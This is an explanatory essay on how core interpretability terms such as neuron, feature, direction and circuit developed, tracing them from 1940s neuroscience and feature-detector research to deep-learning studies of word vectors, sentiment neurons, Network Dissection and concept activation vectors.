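# How the basic terms of AI interpretability changed, and how they shaped its research

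## What the terms point to inside a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks compute internally. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numbers, and nobody decides what those numbers mean. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

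Researchers describe what they find in neural networks with a few terms: neuron, feature, direction, circuit and mechanism. They have redefined most of these at least once since the 1940s, and it is an open question how much the terms influenced which experiments people ran. In a network, the terms refer mostly to lists of numbers and the arithmetic that turns one list into the next.

### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

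A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. An entry in the output list is called a neuron, a term borrowed from brain science, and its value on a given input is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list. To get a neuron's activation, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products, and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations depend on the input.

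Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. That running list is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The attention output comes from a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head scores how well each available token matches the current one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds information from those tokens in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately and contains classic neurons, each of which applies a non-linear function. Heads and MLPs only add to the stream, so its value at any depth equals the starting list plus everything they have added so far, leaving aside a rescaling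 step. This lets researchers ask what a single head contributed.

### One state, two descriptions

If a layer has just two neurons and outputs (3, 4) on some input, we can draw that output on graph paper as an arrow going three squares right and four up.

A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons. The value of the state (3, 4) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is the sum of the products of matching entries, 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Its value along (0.8, −0.6) is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. These two directions have length one and are at right angles, so they serve as axes for the plane just as well as the neurons do. No information is lost, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The layer has two active units when described by its neurons, but one active and one silent unit when described by these directions, and both descriptions are complete and correct.

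Sometimes a network's arithmetic depends on a particular set of axes. Suppose the sums going into ReLU are (3, −4). Applied to the neurons, ReLU gives (3, 0). Along the two directions, the same state is (−1.4, 4.8), and applying ReLU to those numbers would give (0, 4.8), which is (3.84, −2.88) in neuron terms. Because the results differ, the neuron axes are special to ReLU, and researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights on either side to match, and get the same output from the model.

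Even "neuron" is not a settled term. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use it for any single coordinate of a layer's output. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, hold that the word has no meaning where the basis is not privileged. They add that a privileged basis makes it possible, but does not guarantee, that neurons line up with what the network represents.

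### Probing, ablation and patching

Three operations turn up in almost every experiment on a network's internals.

Probing tests whether information is present in a network's activations. To test for tense, for example, a researcher runs the network on many sentences already known to be in the past or present tense, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier to predict the tense from them. In the two-neuron layer, a linear probe would have two weights, which define a direction, and perhaps a constant. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the network uses it. It can show even less if the probing method is badly controlled. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's rival communities, that many such methods seemed to extract more from lists of random numbers than from the lists a network had learned.

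In ablation, researchers remove part of a network and check how the output changes. They usually overwrite an activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. It matters a good deal whether the part they remove is a neuron or a direction. If two neurons have activations (3, 4), setting the first to zero gives (0, 4). This changes only one neuron, but it lowers the reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) from 5 to 3.2 and moves the reading along (0.8, −0.6) from 0 to −2.4. Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead sets both neurons to zero.

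Activation patching swaps in a value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Its activations carry several facts at once: the text is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, the sentence is about a location. Ablation can disturb all of these together. Patching lets the researcher vary one of them:

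1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every activation of interest.

Patching with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model keeps track of the language. The result depends on what differs between the two prompts, so patching gives no information about what they share.

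Patching can copy activations in either direction between a run on the original prompt and a run on an altered one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call clean and corrupted. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the activation it replaced. The two tests can give different results. If a behaviour requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, and corrupting A alone has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

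For the restoring kind of patch, a common score is the share of the behaviour that comes back. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters in words, gives it as

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{s_0 - s_1}$$

where s measures how well the model does on the clean prompt's correct answer: s₀ in the clean run, s₁ in the corrupted run and s₂ in the corrupted run with the patch. Let s be the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris", and suppose it is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If a patch into the Louvre run brings it up to 2, the patch has restored 6/8, or 75 percent. The precision is a little deceptive. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could change the interpretation.

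### Vehicle and content

Researchers usually call the thing they probe or patch a "feature", but the word is ambiguous. Philosophers of mind noticed the same ambiguity long ago in talk about brains. They separate the vehicle of a representation, the internal thing that does the representing, from its content, the thing it stands for. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the coastline is the content. If the reading along (0.6, 0.8) in the two-neuron layer is high whenever the input picture shows a dog's head, that direction is a candidate vehicle and "dog's head" is its content.

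Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found that two of the field's best-known papers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for a property of the input. In their 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network. They also wrote of neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features are properties of the dog. In their 2022 paper on superposition (the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons), Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used "feature" for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also described features as directions in the network's activation space.

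The two senses give different counts of features. If three neurons all respond to dogs' heads, the network has three features in the vehicle sense and one in the content sense. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the two senses also go with different research questions. One question about content is whether a language model represents facts about the world or only patterns among words. Whether it uses single neurons or directions to do so is a separate question about vehicles, and answering one does not answer the other.

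Later definitions have tended to use "feature" for the vehicle, the part of the network that carries the content. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of a network's representations that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. This at least gives the content its own name, "concept", but it does not settle which concept a given structure represents. For example, an activation that rises for every cat in the test pictures may stand for cats or for cat-shaped things, and testing more pictures of cats will not show which.

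### How a term can steer research

A term can affect research by fixing what people count. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, gives a toy example. A model sorts pictures of red cubes, blue cubes, red eggs and blue eggs, and one of its layers represents colour and shape. A researcher could count two features (colour and shape), four (one for each kind of object), or twenty (one for each picture, if the researcher has checked twenty). All three descriptions fit the model's behaviour on those pictures, so the number depends on what the researcher takes a feature to be.

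Mueller and colleagues explain that the choice of unit also determines which tools researchers need to build. Single neurons make a finite list, so a researcher can test every one with roughly one run of the model per neuron. Sets of neurons are too numerous to search in full, since a hundred neurons have more than 10³⁰ possible subsets. Directions are infinite, and the weights that define them are not part of the network, so researchers have to learn those weights with an added tool. With labelled examples, they can use a probe. Without them, they can use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. A group that moves from "neuron" to "direction" therefore takes on an additional tool, which has errors of its own. Mueller and colleagues also note that most causal work had stayed with linear units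 such as these, despite evidence that some concepts are easier to extract with non-linear tools.

The meaning of "feature" also affects how researchers measure success. Depending on the settings the experimenter chooses, a sparse autoencoder may find several narrow units instead of one broad one, a result known as feature splitting. Many researchers treat this as a defect, which it is if "feature" means a member of the network's single true set of parts. Williams and colleagues doubt that such a set exists, and would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the model does. By that standard, the same result may be no worse than a choice of magnification.

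Genetics offers a precedent in which all of this happened at once. *Rethinking the Meaning of Genetic Determinism* (Keller, 1993) traces the phrase "gene action" through the 1920s and 1930s, when geneticists used it freely although none of them could say what a gene was or did. Embryologists at the time were asking how one egg becomes a body with many kinds of cell when all of them seem to carry the same genes. In 1932 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant recast the problem as "How do genes produce their effects?", a question that could be studied without an embryo. George Beadle and Edward Tatum studied it in the mould *Neurospora* and concluded, in work published in 1941, that each gene makes one enzyme, an idea that helped lead to molecular biology. The question of why cells with the same genes turn out differently got much less attention. Keller concludes that the phrase was immensely productive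 for genetics but held back the study of development.

But her history could also mean that the phrase spread because the method was successful, rather than helping to make it successful. By the mid-1920s, geneticists could already track inheritance in flies and corn with a rigour that few other biologists could match.

### What would count as evidence

The same doubt applies to interpretability, where tools, funding and institutions changed along with the vocabulary. Feest (2010), in *Concepts as Tools in the Experimental Generation of Knowledge in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, asked how scientists conceive of an object when they know little about it, and how that conception then affects the way they study it. Three kinds of evidence bear on this question for neural networks.

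Researchers sometimes state their reasons. Barez and colleagues write that the field's core hypotheses, though not rigorously proven, "have shaped methodological choices". They are well placed to know, but they are looking back in a survey, and their statement is about hypotheses, which can guide research whatever they are called. It would be stronger evidence if researchers said, in the paper introducing a tool, that they built it because they took features to be directions.

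A delay can be stronger evidence that a term shaped research. If the data and methods for testing a hypothesis existed for years, but nobody ran the test until the key term changed its meaning, the old meaning may have caused the delay. Anyone who had recorded (3, 4) to study two neurons also had what they needed to compute the 5. But finding the right direction among infinitely many is much harder than measuring activity along a known one, so a delay is weak evidence until one has ruled out a missing tool, a shortage of computing power, or models too small to be worth studying.

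The closest thing to a natural experiment on whether words influence research is a pair of groups that study the same objects under different names. Activation patching alone has also been called interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, according to Heimersheim and Nanda. If words strongly influence research, groups with different vocabularies should end up running different experiments. But Saphra and Wiegreffe report that newcomers who called their work "mechanistic" often reinvented methods, and rediscovered findings, that language researchers had published years before under other names. This seems to be evidence against a strong influence, at least on the choice of methods. The two groups also differed in training, funding and where they published, so even where their experiments did differ, vocabulary would be only one of several possible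 causes.

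## Neurons and feature detectors in brain science, 1943 to the 1980s

The word "neuron" entered computing as a deliberate simplification of the brain cell. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described nets of idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent. Time moves in steps, and a neuron fires at step t if enough of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs did:

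$$N(t)=1 \iff \sum_i x_i(t-1)\ge\theta \ \text{ and no inhibitory input fired at } t-1$$

Here each x is 1 if that excitatory input fired and 0 if it did not. The threshold θ and the wiring are fixed. With two inputs, a threshold of 2 gives a logical "and", and a threshold of 1 gives "or".

One of their examples is an illusion of the skin. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm, but if it stays longer it feels only cold. Let N₁ and N₂ be receptors for heat and cold, and N₃ and N₄ the neurons whose firing goes with feeling heat and cold. Then

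$$N_3(t) = N_1(t-1)\ \text{or}\ [\,N_2(t-3)\ \text{and not}\ N_2(t-2)\,]$$

$$N_4(t) = N_2(t-2)\ \text{and}\ N_2(t-1)$$

A cold touch of one step makes N₃ fire but not N₄, while a longer touch makes N₄ fire with no warmth beforehand.

McCulloch and Pitts showed that for any state of a net in which at least one neuron fires, one can add a neuron that fires exactly when the net is in that state. Their proof that such a neuron is possible is not evidence that a brain contains one. They also wrote that if the mind has smallest units, which they called "psychons", a psychon "can be no less than the activity of a single neuron".

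The idea soon spread to computing. According to KubeDojo's *The Neural Abstraction*, an online history, the 1943 paper was the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for the EDVAC, an early computer. Later artificial neurons used a weighted sum of inputs instead of a simple count, and training could change the weights.

The 1943 paper also uses the word "circuit", meaning a closed loop of neurons. Activity could travel around the loop indefinitely, so a net could hold a trace of something long past. Interpretability researchers no longer use the word in this sense.

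### What the frog's eye responds to

In 1938 the physiologist Keffer Hartline sorted the fibres of the frog's optic nerve by their response to a small spot of light. Some fired when the spot came on, some when it went off, and some at both moments. In 1953 Horace Barlow found that the on-off cells respond to differences in light within their receptive field, the patch of retina that affects them, and are very sensitive to movement. Mollon (1977) recalls in *Neural Analysis* that Barlow noted cells like these could serve a frog as "fly detectors".

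In 1959 Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, questioned the spots themselves. If the eye is built to pick out certain patterns, they argued, then laws found with spots of light could be true and still misleading. They placed a frog in front of a metal hemisphere and used magnets to move objects across its inner surface while they recorded from single fibres. They found four main types:

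| Type | What makes the fibre fire |
|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | A sharp edge that enters the receptive field, even after it stops |
| Net convexity | A small dark object with a curved or cornered outline |
| Moving edge | Any visible edge, but only while it moves |
| Net dimming | A fall in the light over a wide area |

The convexity fibres interested Lettvin and colleagues most. These fibres did not respond to a straight dark edge, or to a colour photograph of grass and flowers when the researchers waved it about. A fibre fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

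They also stated their rule for naming a fibre, which was to find the quality in the stimulus that excites it most and name the fibre after that quality. This is an operational definition, and the name a fibre gets depends on which stimuli the experimenter tries.

In the frog paper, "features" are properties of what the animal sees, and the fibre is a "detector". The later phrase "feature detector" keeps the two separate. The idea owed something to engineering. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), Barlow wrote that the frog's cells were performing "feature extraction", which engineers around 1959 were coming to see as a necessary early step in machine pattern recognition. His account is a recollection, but the frog paper supports it by thanking Oliver Selfridge, whose experiments with pattern-recognising machines "helped drive us to this work".

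Barlow also explained how he had missed one of their findings, that some cells respond to movement in one direction and not the other. He had once looked for this effect in frogs, because he suspected that each eye's cells responded only to the direction of movement that makes a frog's eyes follow a scene. The cells did not fit this prediction. A few seemed to prefer some direction, but usually not the one he expected, and he let the matter drop. He gave two reasons, though he could not say which mattered more. His equipment could hardly produce smooth movement in several directions, and his main interest at the time was how cells tell a weak signal from noise, which led him to focus on measurements of light intensity.

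### Lines, and diagrams of how cells might detect them

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats in 1958, using spots of light as stimuli. In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) describes a cell that barely responded for three or four hours. Then, as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it did so only when the shadow fell within a narrow range of angles.

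Hubel and Wiesel went on to sort cortical cells into types. A "simple" cell responds to a line at one angle and in one position. A "complex" cell needs the right angle but responds to the line anywhere in its receptive field. A "hypercomplex" cell responds less if the line is too long. They also proposed wiring that could produce such responses. A simple cell that adds up inputs from cells whose receptive fields lie in a row would respond to a line along that row. A complex cell that adds up inputs from simple cells with the same preferred angle but different positions would respond to a line at that angle in any of those positions.

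Hubel used "circuit" to mean wiring proposed to explain why a cell responds as it does. He listed the reverberating loops of earlier theory among ideas that looked "almost outrageous" in hindsight. His sense of the word is much closer than the earlier one to the sense that interpretability researchers took up in 2020, but his circuits were mostly guesses. He called the published diagrams a few of many plausible examples, and said that nobody yet knew the real wiring that makes a cell respond best to a particular angle.

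By 1977, experiments had cast doubt on the proposed sequence from simple to complex cells. Mollon reports that some complex cells responded sooner than any simple cell in the same sample, which is hard to explain if their signals all have to pass through simple cells. Complex cells also often responded best to fast movements that hardly affected simple cells.

Hubel also objected to the name "line detector", because a cell that responds to a short edge at a certain angle will respond just as well when that edge is part of a curve. He thought that seeing a line or a curve probably depends on a whole set of cells, and that how the brain combines their signals was "still a complete mystery".

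### The neuron doctrine

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow drew a general theory from this work and stated it as five "dogmas". The first is that to understand the nervous system, one should study interactions between cells, not anything larger or smaller. The second is that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active cells as possible. The third is that experience, as well as early development, fits each cell's "trigger feature" to patterns that recur in the input. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level cells, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The fifth is that rapid firing means high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

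In his 1969 paper, Barlow had proposed that a cell's activity measures how sure the system can be that a feature is present, which need not match how much of the feature there is. For a cell whose trigger feature is an increase in light, the signal should be −log p, where p is the probability of receiving the observed light if the light had not increased. The signal is therefore 1 if p is 1 in 10, and 3 if p is 1 in 1,000. Recordings from the cat's retina had some of the predicted shape, though the real cells levelled off at about 100 impulses a second.

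### The grandmother cell

The best-known version of the single-cell idea began as a joke. In a course at MIT around 1969, Jerome Lettvin told his students about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon who finds brain cells that respond only to a person's mother, whether she is seen in the flesh or in a caricature, and from any angle. The surgeon removes these cells from the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, who can then remember his mother's red dress and blintzes but not his mother. The surgeon next turns to "grandmother cells". *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reprints the story, which has some 18,000 mother cells, although later writers often took the idea to be one cell per grandmother.

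Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same thing in 1967. Konorski predicted "gnostic units" for faces, hands, places and other categories, and grouped the units for each category in a region of cortex whose loss would destroy recognition of that category. He developed the idea by extending Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy and combining it with studies of brain damage.

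Gross and his colleagues then reported cells in the monkey's temporal cortex that responded selectively to hands and faces. Gross later wrote that Konorski's idea, Lettvin's frog work, Hubel and Wiesel's findings and local talk of grandmother cells had "probably primed" these observations. His recollection is good evidence, although he was writing thirty years later and named several influences at once. Most of the face cells were not grandmother cells in the strict sense, because even the most selective usually fired, more weakly, to a variety of other faces.

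Mollon objected that no experiment can show that a cell responds to only one kind of stimulus, because an experimenter can never try every stimulus and an untried one might excite the cell just as strongly. One team had reported cells in the monkey's auditory cortex that responded to a single class of call, but a more thorough study found that most cells responded to several. Mollon also argued that such cells could not explain how we link an object to properties it has only by chance. Someone watching traffic can report that the Volkswagen is yellow and slow and the Citroën silver and fast. A cell that responds to Volkswagens of every colour does not signal the colour, so something else must link "yellow" to the right car. A separate cell for every combination would not explain how we recognise a Volkswagen whatever its colour.

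*Grandmother cells* (2016), a later review, found no reported patient who had lost the ability to recognise a single, highly familiar object. This is evidence against the idea that recognising each object depends on one irreplaceable cell. It is weaker evidence against Lettvin's version, because an injury would have to destroy thousands of cells and spare their neighbours to cause such a loss.

By the 1990s textbooks regularly mentioned the grandmother cell, often, according to Gross, as a "straw man or foil" for theories that spread a representation over many cells. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) argues that the idea was a failure worth studying. The term combined three findings: cells respond selectively, similar cells cluster together, and signals converge as they move up a hierarchy. But nobody settled whether a grandmother cell stood for one person or a category, or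 whether it responded to a voice or a smell as well as a face. Barwich mainly objects that people applied the name to any highly selective cell and so overlooked the different mechanisms that could make a cell selective.

Barwich's chief example comes from after 2000. Researchers found cells in human patients that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and some of these also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Barwich takes this as a sign of learned associations and of sparse coding, in which a small group of cells represents each item. The researchers put "not 'Grandmother-cell' coding" in a paper's title, so they were still using the old idea to describe their findings, though it is less clear whether it helped them make those findings.

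### Codes spread over many cells

The physiologist Charles Sherrington had already taken the rival view in 1940, when he rejected the idea of one ruling cell in favour of "a million-fold democracy" of cells. For a long time, this view lacked a precise account of how a population of cells could carry a message.

In Mollon's account of visual after-effects, the cells are ordinary feature detectors, but no single one determines what a person sees. After someone looks at a striped pattern for a minute, slightly finer stripes look finer than they are. Mollon explains this with a row of cells, each tuned to a different stripe width but with overlapping ranges, and assumes that what we see depends on where activity peaks along the row. Staring at the first pattern tires the cells tuned to it most and their neighbours somewhat less, so the peak for the finer stripes shifts towards cells tuned to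 even finer stripes.

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described the idea for artificial networks under the name "distributed representation". Each concept is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. A network with four neurons, A to D, can represent four objects if each object has its own neuron. It can represent six if each object is a pair of active neurons, such as AB for a dog, CD for a cat, AC for a horse and BD for a bird. But the patterns become ambiguous when several objects appear at once, because a dog with a cat activates all four neurons, and so does a horse with a bird.

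To a researcher recording only from neuron A, it would look like a rather poor detector, because it is active for dogs, horses and one other object. The recording would not show that reading all four neurons together identifies each object exactly.

### Electrodes or doctrine

This makes the electrode an obvious candidate explanation for why single cells dominated. Hubel recalls that the visual cortex was plainly a "gold mine", but that nobody could exploit it without a way to record from single cells for hours while the eyes stayed still. When Vernon Mountcastle reported on some 900 cells from another part of the cortex, the number seemed astronomic. The order of events also supports this explanation, since most of the famous recordings came at least ten years before Barlow's doctrine, and Hubel stressed how few ideas he and Wiesel had about what cortical cells might do. Barwich links the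 later change in outlook to the growing ability to record from many cells at once.

The findings depended on the choice of stimuli as well as on the electrode. Lettvin and colleagues used an improved electrode, but they noted that ordinary ones picked up much the same fibres. Their experiment differed from others in its stimuli, which they chose because they had a different idea of what the eye does. Barlow (1961) argued that such research had to start from hypotheses, because anyone who studied the relay stations of the senses without possible answers in mind would get "lost in a mass of irrelevant detail". He suggested, among other answers, that these stations detect "passwords", patterns with a special meaning for the animal. Even Hubel and Wiesel (1962), who lacked such a theory, kept showing shapes to the cat as they advanced the electrode, so that they would also find cells that were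 silent without a stimulus. This method would still miss a silent cell that responded only to shapes they had not tried.

Recording one cell at a time did not rule out a population theory either. A researcher could present the same stimuli while recording from one cell after another and then combine the results, although this would miss anything that depended on the cells' joint timing. In the frog's brain, Lettvin and colleagues could even record from a group of similar fibres with one electrode. They welcomed this because the differences between individual fibres cancelled out, whereas in a distributed code those differences carry some of the information. Their electrode often could not separate the fibres, so they had little chance to study the differences anyway.

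Researchers seem to have gathered data cell by cell mainly because of the electrode, and to have so often interpreted each cell as a separate message mainly because of the doctrine. Some doubted that interpretation but had no other. Hubel and Wiesel wrote in 1979, in a passage that Barwich quotes, that they doubted there was a grandmother cell but had "no good alternative to offer". The electrode's limits don't apply to an artificial network, where a researcher can read every neuron at once. Yet many of those who looked inside deep networks after 2013 again began with one neuron at a time.

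## Single neurons or directions: deep learning from 2013 to 2021

In 2013, two papers gave researchers reason to doubt that single neurons were the right thing to study in a deep network. The doubt came partly from research on words, where directions proved surprisingly useful.

### Arithmetic with word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a model learns for each word in its vocabulary. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) set out to learn word vectors from billions of words with less computation, so they left out the non-linear hidden layer that earlier models had. One of their models, skip-gram, predicts the words near a given word.

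Tomas Mikolov and other colleagues had already noticed that one can do arithmetic with word vectors:

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}$$

This works if the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Suppose each word's vector had only two numbers, with "man" at (1, 1), "woman" at (1.6, 1.8) and "king" at (4, 2). The step from "man" to "woman" is then (0.6, 0.8), a direction that involves both numbers. Adding it to "king" gives (4.6, 2.8), and the method succeeds if "queen" is the remaining word closest to that point in angle.

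Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions they called semantic (if Athens goes with Greece, what goes with Oslo?) and 10,675 they called syntactic (if "walking" goes with "walked", what goes with "swimming"?). They accepted only exact matches and ruled out the words in the question as answers, which makes the task easier. Their best model got 65.6 percent right. Averaging the step over ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, as expected if each pair gives a noisy copy of a shared direction.

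The test was narrower than the queen example suggests. Four of its five kinds of semantic question concerned places or their currencies. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, a 2020 thesis, found that the test set does not measure what the broad labels "semantic" and "syntactic" imply, partly because the syntactic questions mostly use frequent words with regular endings. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that critics also found that the geometry of word vectors depends heavily on how common a word is, but still see the influence of vector arithmetic in much later work on language models, including the 2024 study of a "refusal direction".

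Word arithmetic gives no reason to favour neurons over other axes. Rotating all the word vectors together keeps the angles between them the same, so every answer stays the same too.

### Random directions in image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued from this that single entries of a word vector probably carry no meaning. They then reported something similar for image classifiers. Since at least 2009, researchers had interpreted neurons by finding the images that activated them most. Szegedy and colleagues ran the same search for random directions:

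$$x_{\text{neuron}} = \arg\max_x \; \phi(x)\cdot e_i \qquad x_{\text{direction}} = \arg\max_x \; \phi(x)\cdot v$$

Here φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations on image x, and v is a random direction. The list eᵢ has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, so the left-hand search finds the image that activates neuron i most.

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated single neurons with those furthest along random directions, using a network that classifies handwritten digits and AlexNet, which classifies photographs. The digits that most activated one neuron shared a round lower stroke, while those furthest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The photographs in each group also seemed to share something. The researchers concluded that "it is the space, rather than the individual units," that holds the meaning.

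This was weak evidence for such a broad claim. They judged the images by eye and gave no score. They also showed no rows of randomly picked images for comparison, so a reader cannot tell how easily people find a common stroke in any ten digits. The paper is much better known for its other finding, that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it.

### A neuron for sentiment

Four years later, a team at OpenAI came across a neuron that seemed to do what a feature detector should. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order and updates a running state. It had 4,096 neurons and was trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The team then trained a simple classifier on the network's state to separate positive reviews from negative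 ones.

They had few labelled examples, so they added a penalty on the absolute size of the classifier's weights, which pushes most of them to zero. One of the neurons that still contributed stood out. A threshold on this neuron alone classified 92.30 percent of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. When the team fixed the neuron's value at 1, the network wrote positive reviews, and at −1 it wrote negative ones, though some of the negative reviews contained a positive sentence.

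The penalty favours solutions that use few neurons over equally accurate ones that spread the weight over many. This made a single neuron easier to find, but it could not have made an uninformative neuron score 92.30 percent. Radford and colleagues did not know why sentiment was concentrated in one neuron, but suggested that the LSTM might encourage this because its gates multiply the state neuron by neuron.

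### Network Dissection and the rotation test

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested Szegedy and colleagues' claim with a score in place of a judgement by eye. They worked with convolutional networks, in which each neuron applies the same weights at every position in an image and so produces a map of activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Assemble a large set of pictures with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel.
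2. For each neuron, find the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across the whole set.
3. Compare the regions above that level with the regions labelled for each concept.
4. Call the neuron a detector for its best-matching concept if the match is good enough, and count how many different concepts the layer detects.

The match is the area the two regions share, divided by the area that either one covers:

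$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{active} \cap \text{labelled}|}{|\text{active} \cup \text{labelled}|}$$

Bau and colleagues required a score above 0.04, which is lenient. If the neuron marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since 8 divided by the 192 pixels in either area is about 0.042. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also had people check the labels. For neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that raters had found interpretable, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by people.

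The rotation test replaced the 256 neurons of that layer, in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. The number of concepts detected fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the rotated network classifies every picture exactly as before. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, found a significant fall in two networks. It also found that the best single neuron matched most concepts better than the best rotated direction did.

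Bau and colleagues knew from earlier work that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several neurons. They still measured single neurons because they wanted to know how "disentangled" a network is, meaning how far it keeps one concept per neuron. By this definition, a network fails to disentangle a concept that it represents with three neurons, even if those neurons together represent it perfectly well.

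### How both results could be right

Skip-gram's word vectors have no privileged basis, whereas AlexNet's ReLU and an LSTM's gates give some reason to expect meaning to line up with individual neurons. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because Szegedy and colleagues also used AlexNet, and Radford and colleagues mention a study that found small groups of entries in word vectors closely tied to particular tasks.

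The two teams also measured different things. Suppose a direction mixes a dog detector, a wheel detector and a lamp detector. The ten pictures furthest along it might all show dogs, so the direction would look meaningful to a person. But the top 0.5 percent of positions would also include wheels and lamps, so the overlap with "dog" could fall below the threshold. Random directions can therefore look meaningful from their top few pictures and still match few concepts overall. The 2013 observation may be correct, but Szegedy and colleagues were wrong to infer from it that neurons are no better than random directions for reading a network.

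Neither team compared neurons with directions chosen to match a concept. A random direction in a layer of 256 neurons gives each neuron a weight of around 1/16, so it mixes a little of every neuron. Single neurons beat random directions in Bau and colleagues' test, but a direction chosen to match a concept might beat the best neuron.

### Directions learned from examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) described a way to pick such directions in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find the direction for "striped" in an image classifier, they trained a linear probe on one layer to tell pictures of striped things from random pictures. They called the probe's direction, which points towards the striped examples, a "concept activation vector".

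Kim and colleagues then went beyond probing and measured whether the network's answer is sensitive to this direction. For each picture of a zebra, they calculated how fast the "zebra" score h changes as the activations move along the vector v:

$$S = \nabla h \cdot v$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the score rises by 2 for each unit of the first and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. Along (0.6, 0.8), the score changes by 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The concept's overall score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

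Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures each time, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In one layer, this check removed a false result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras.

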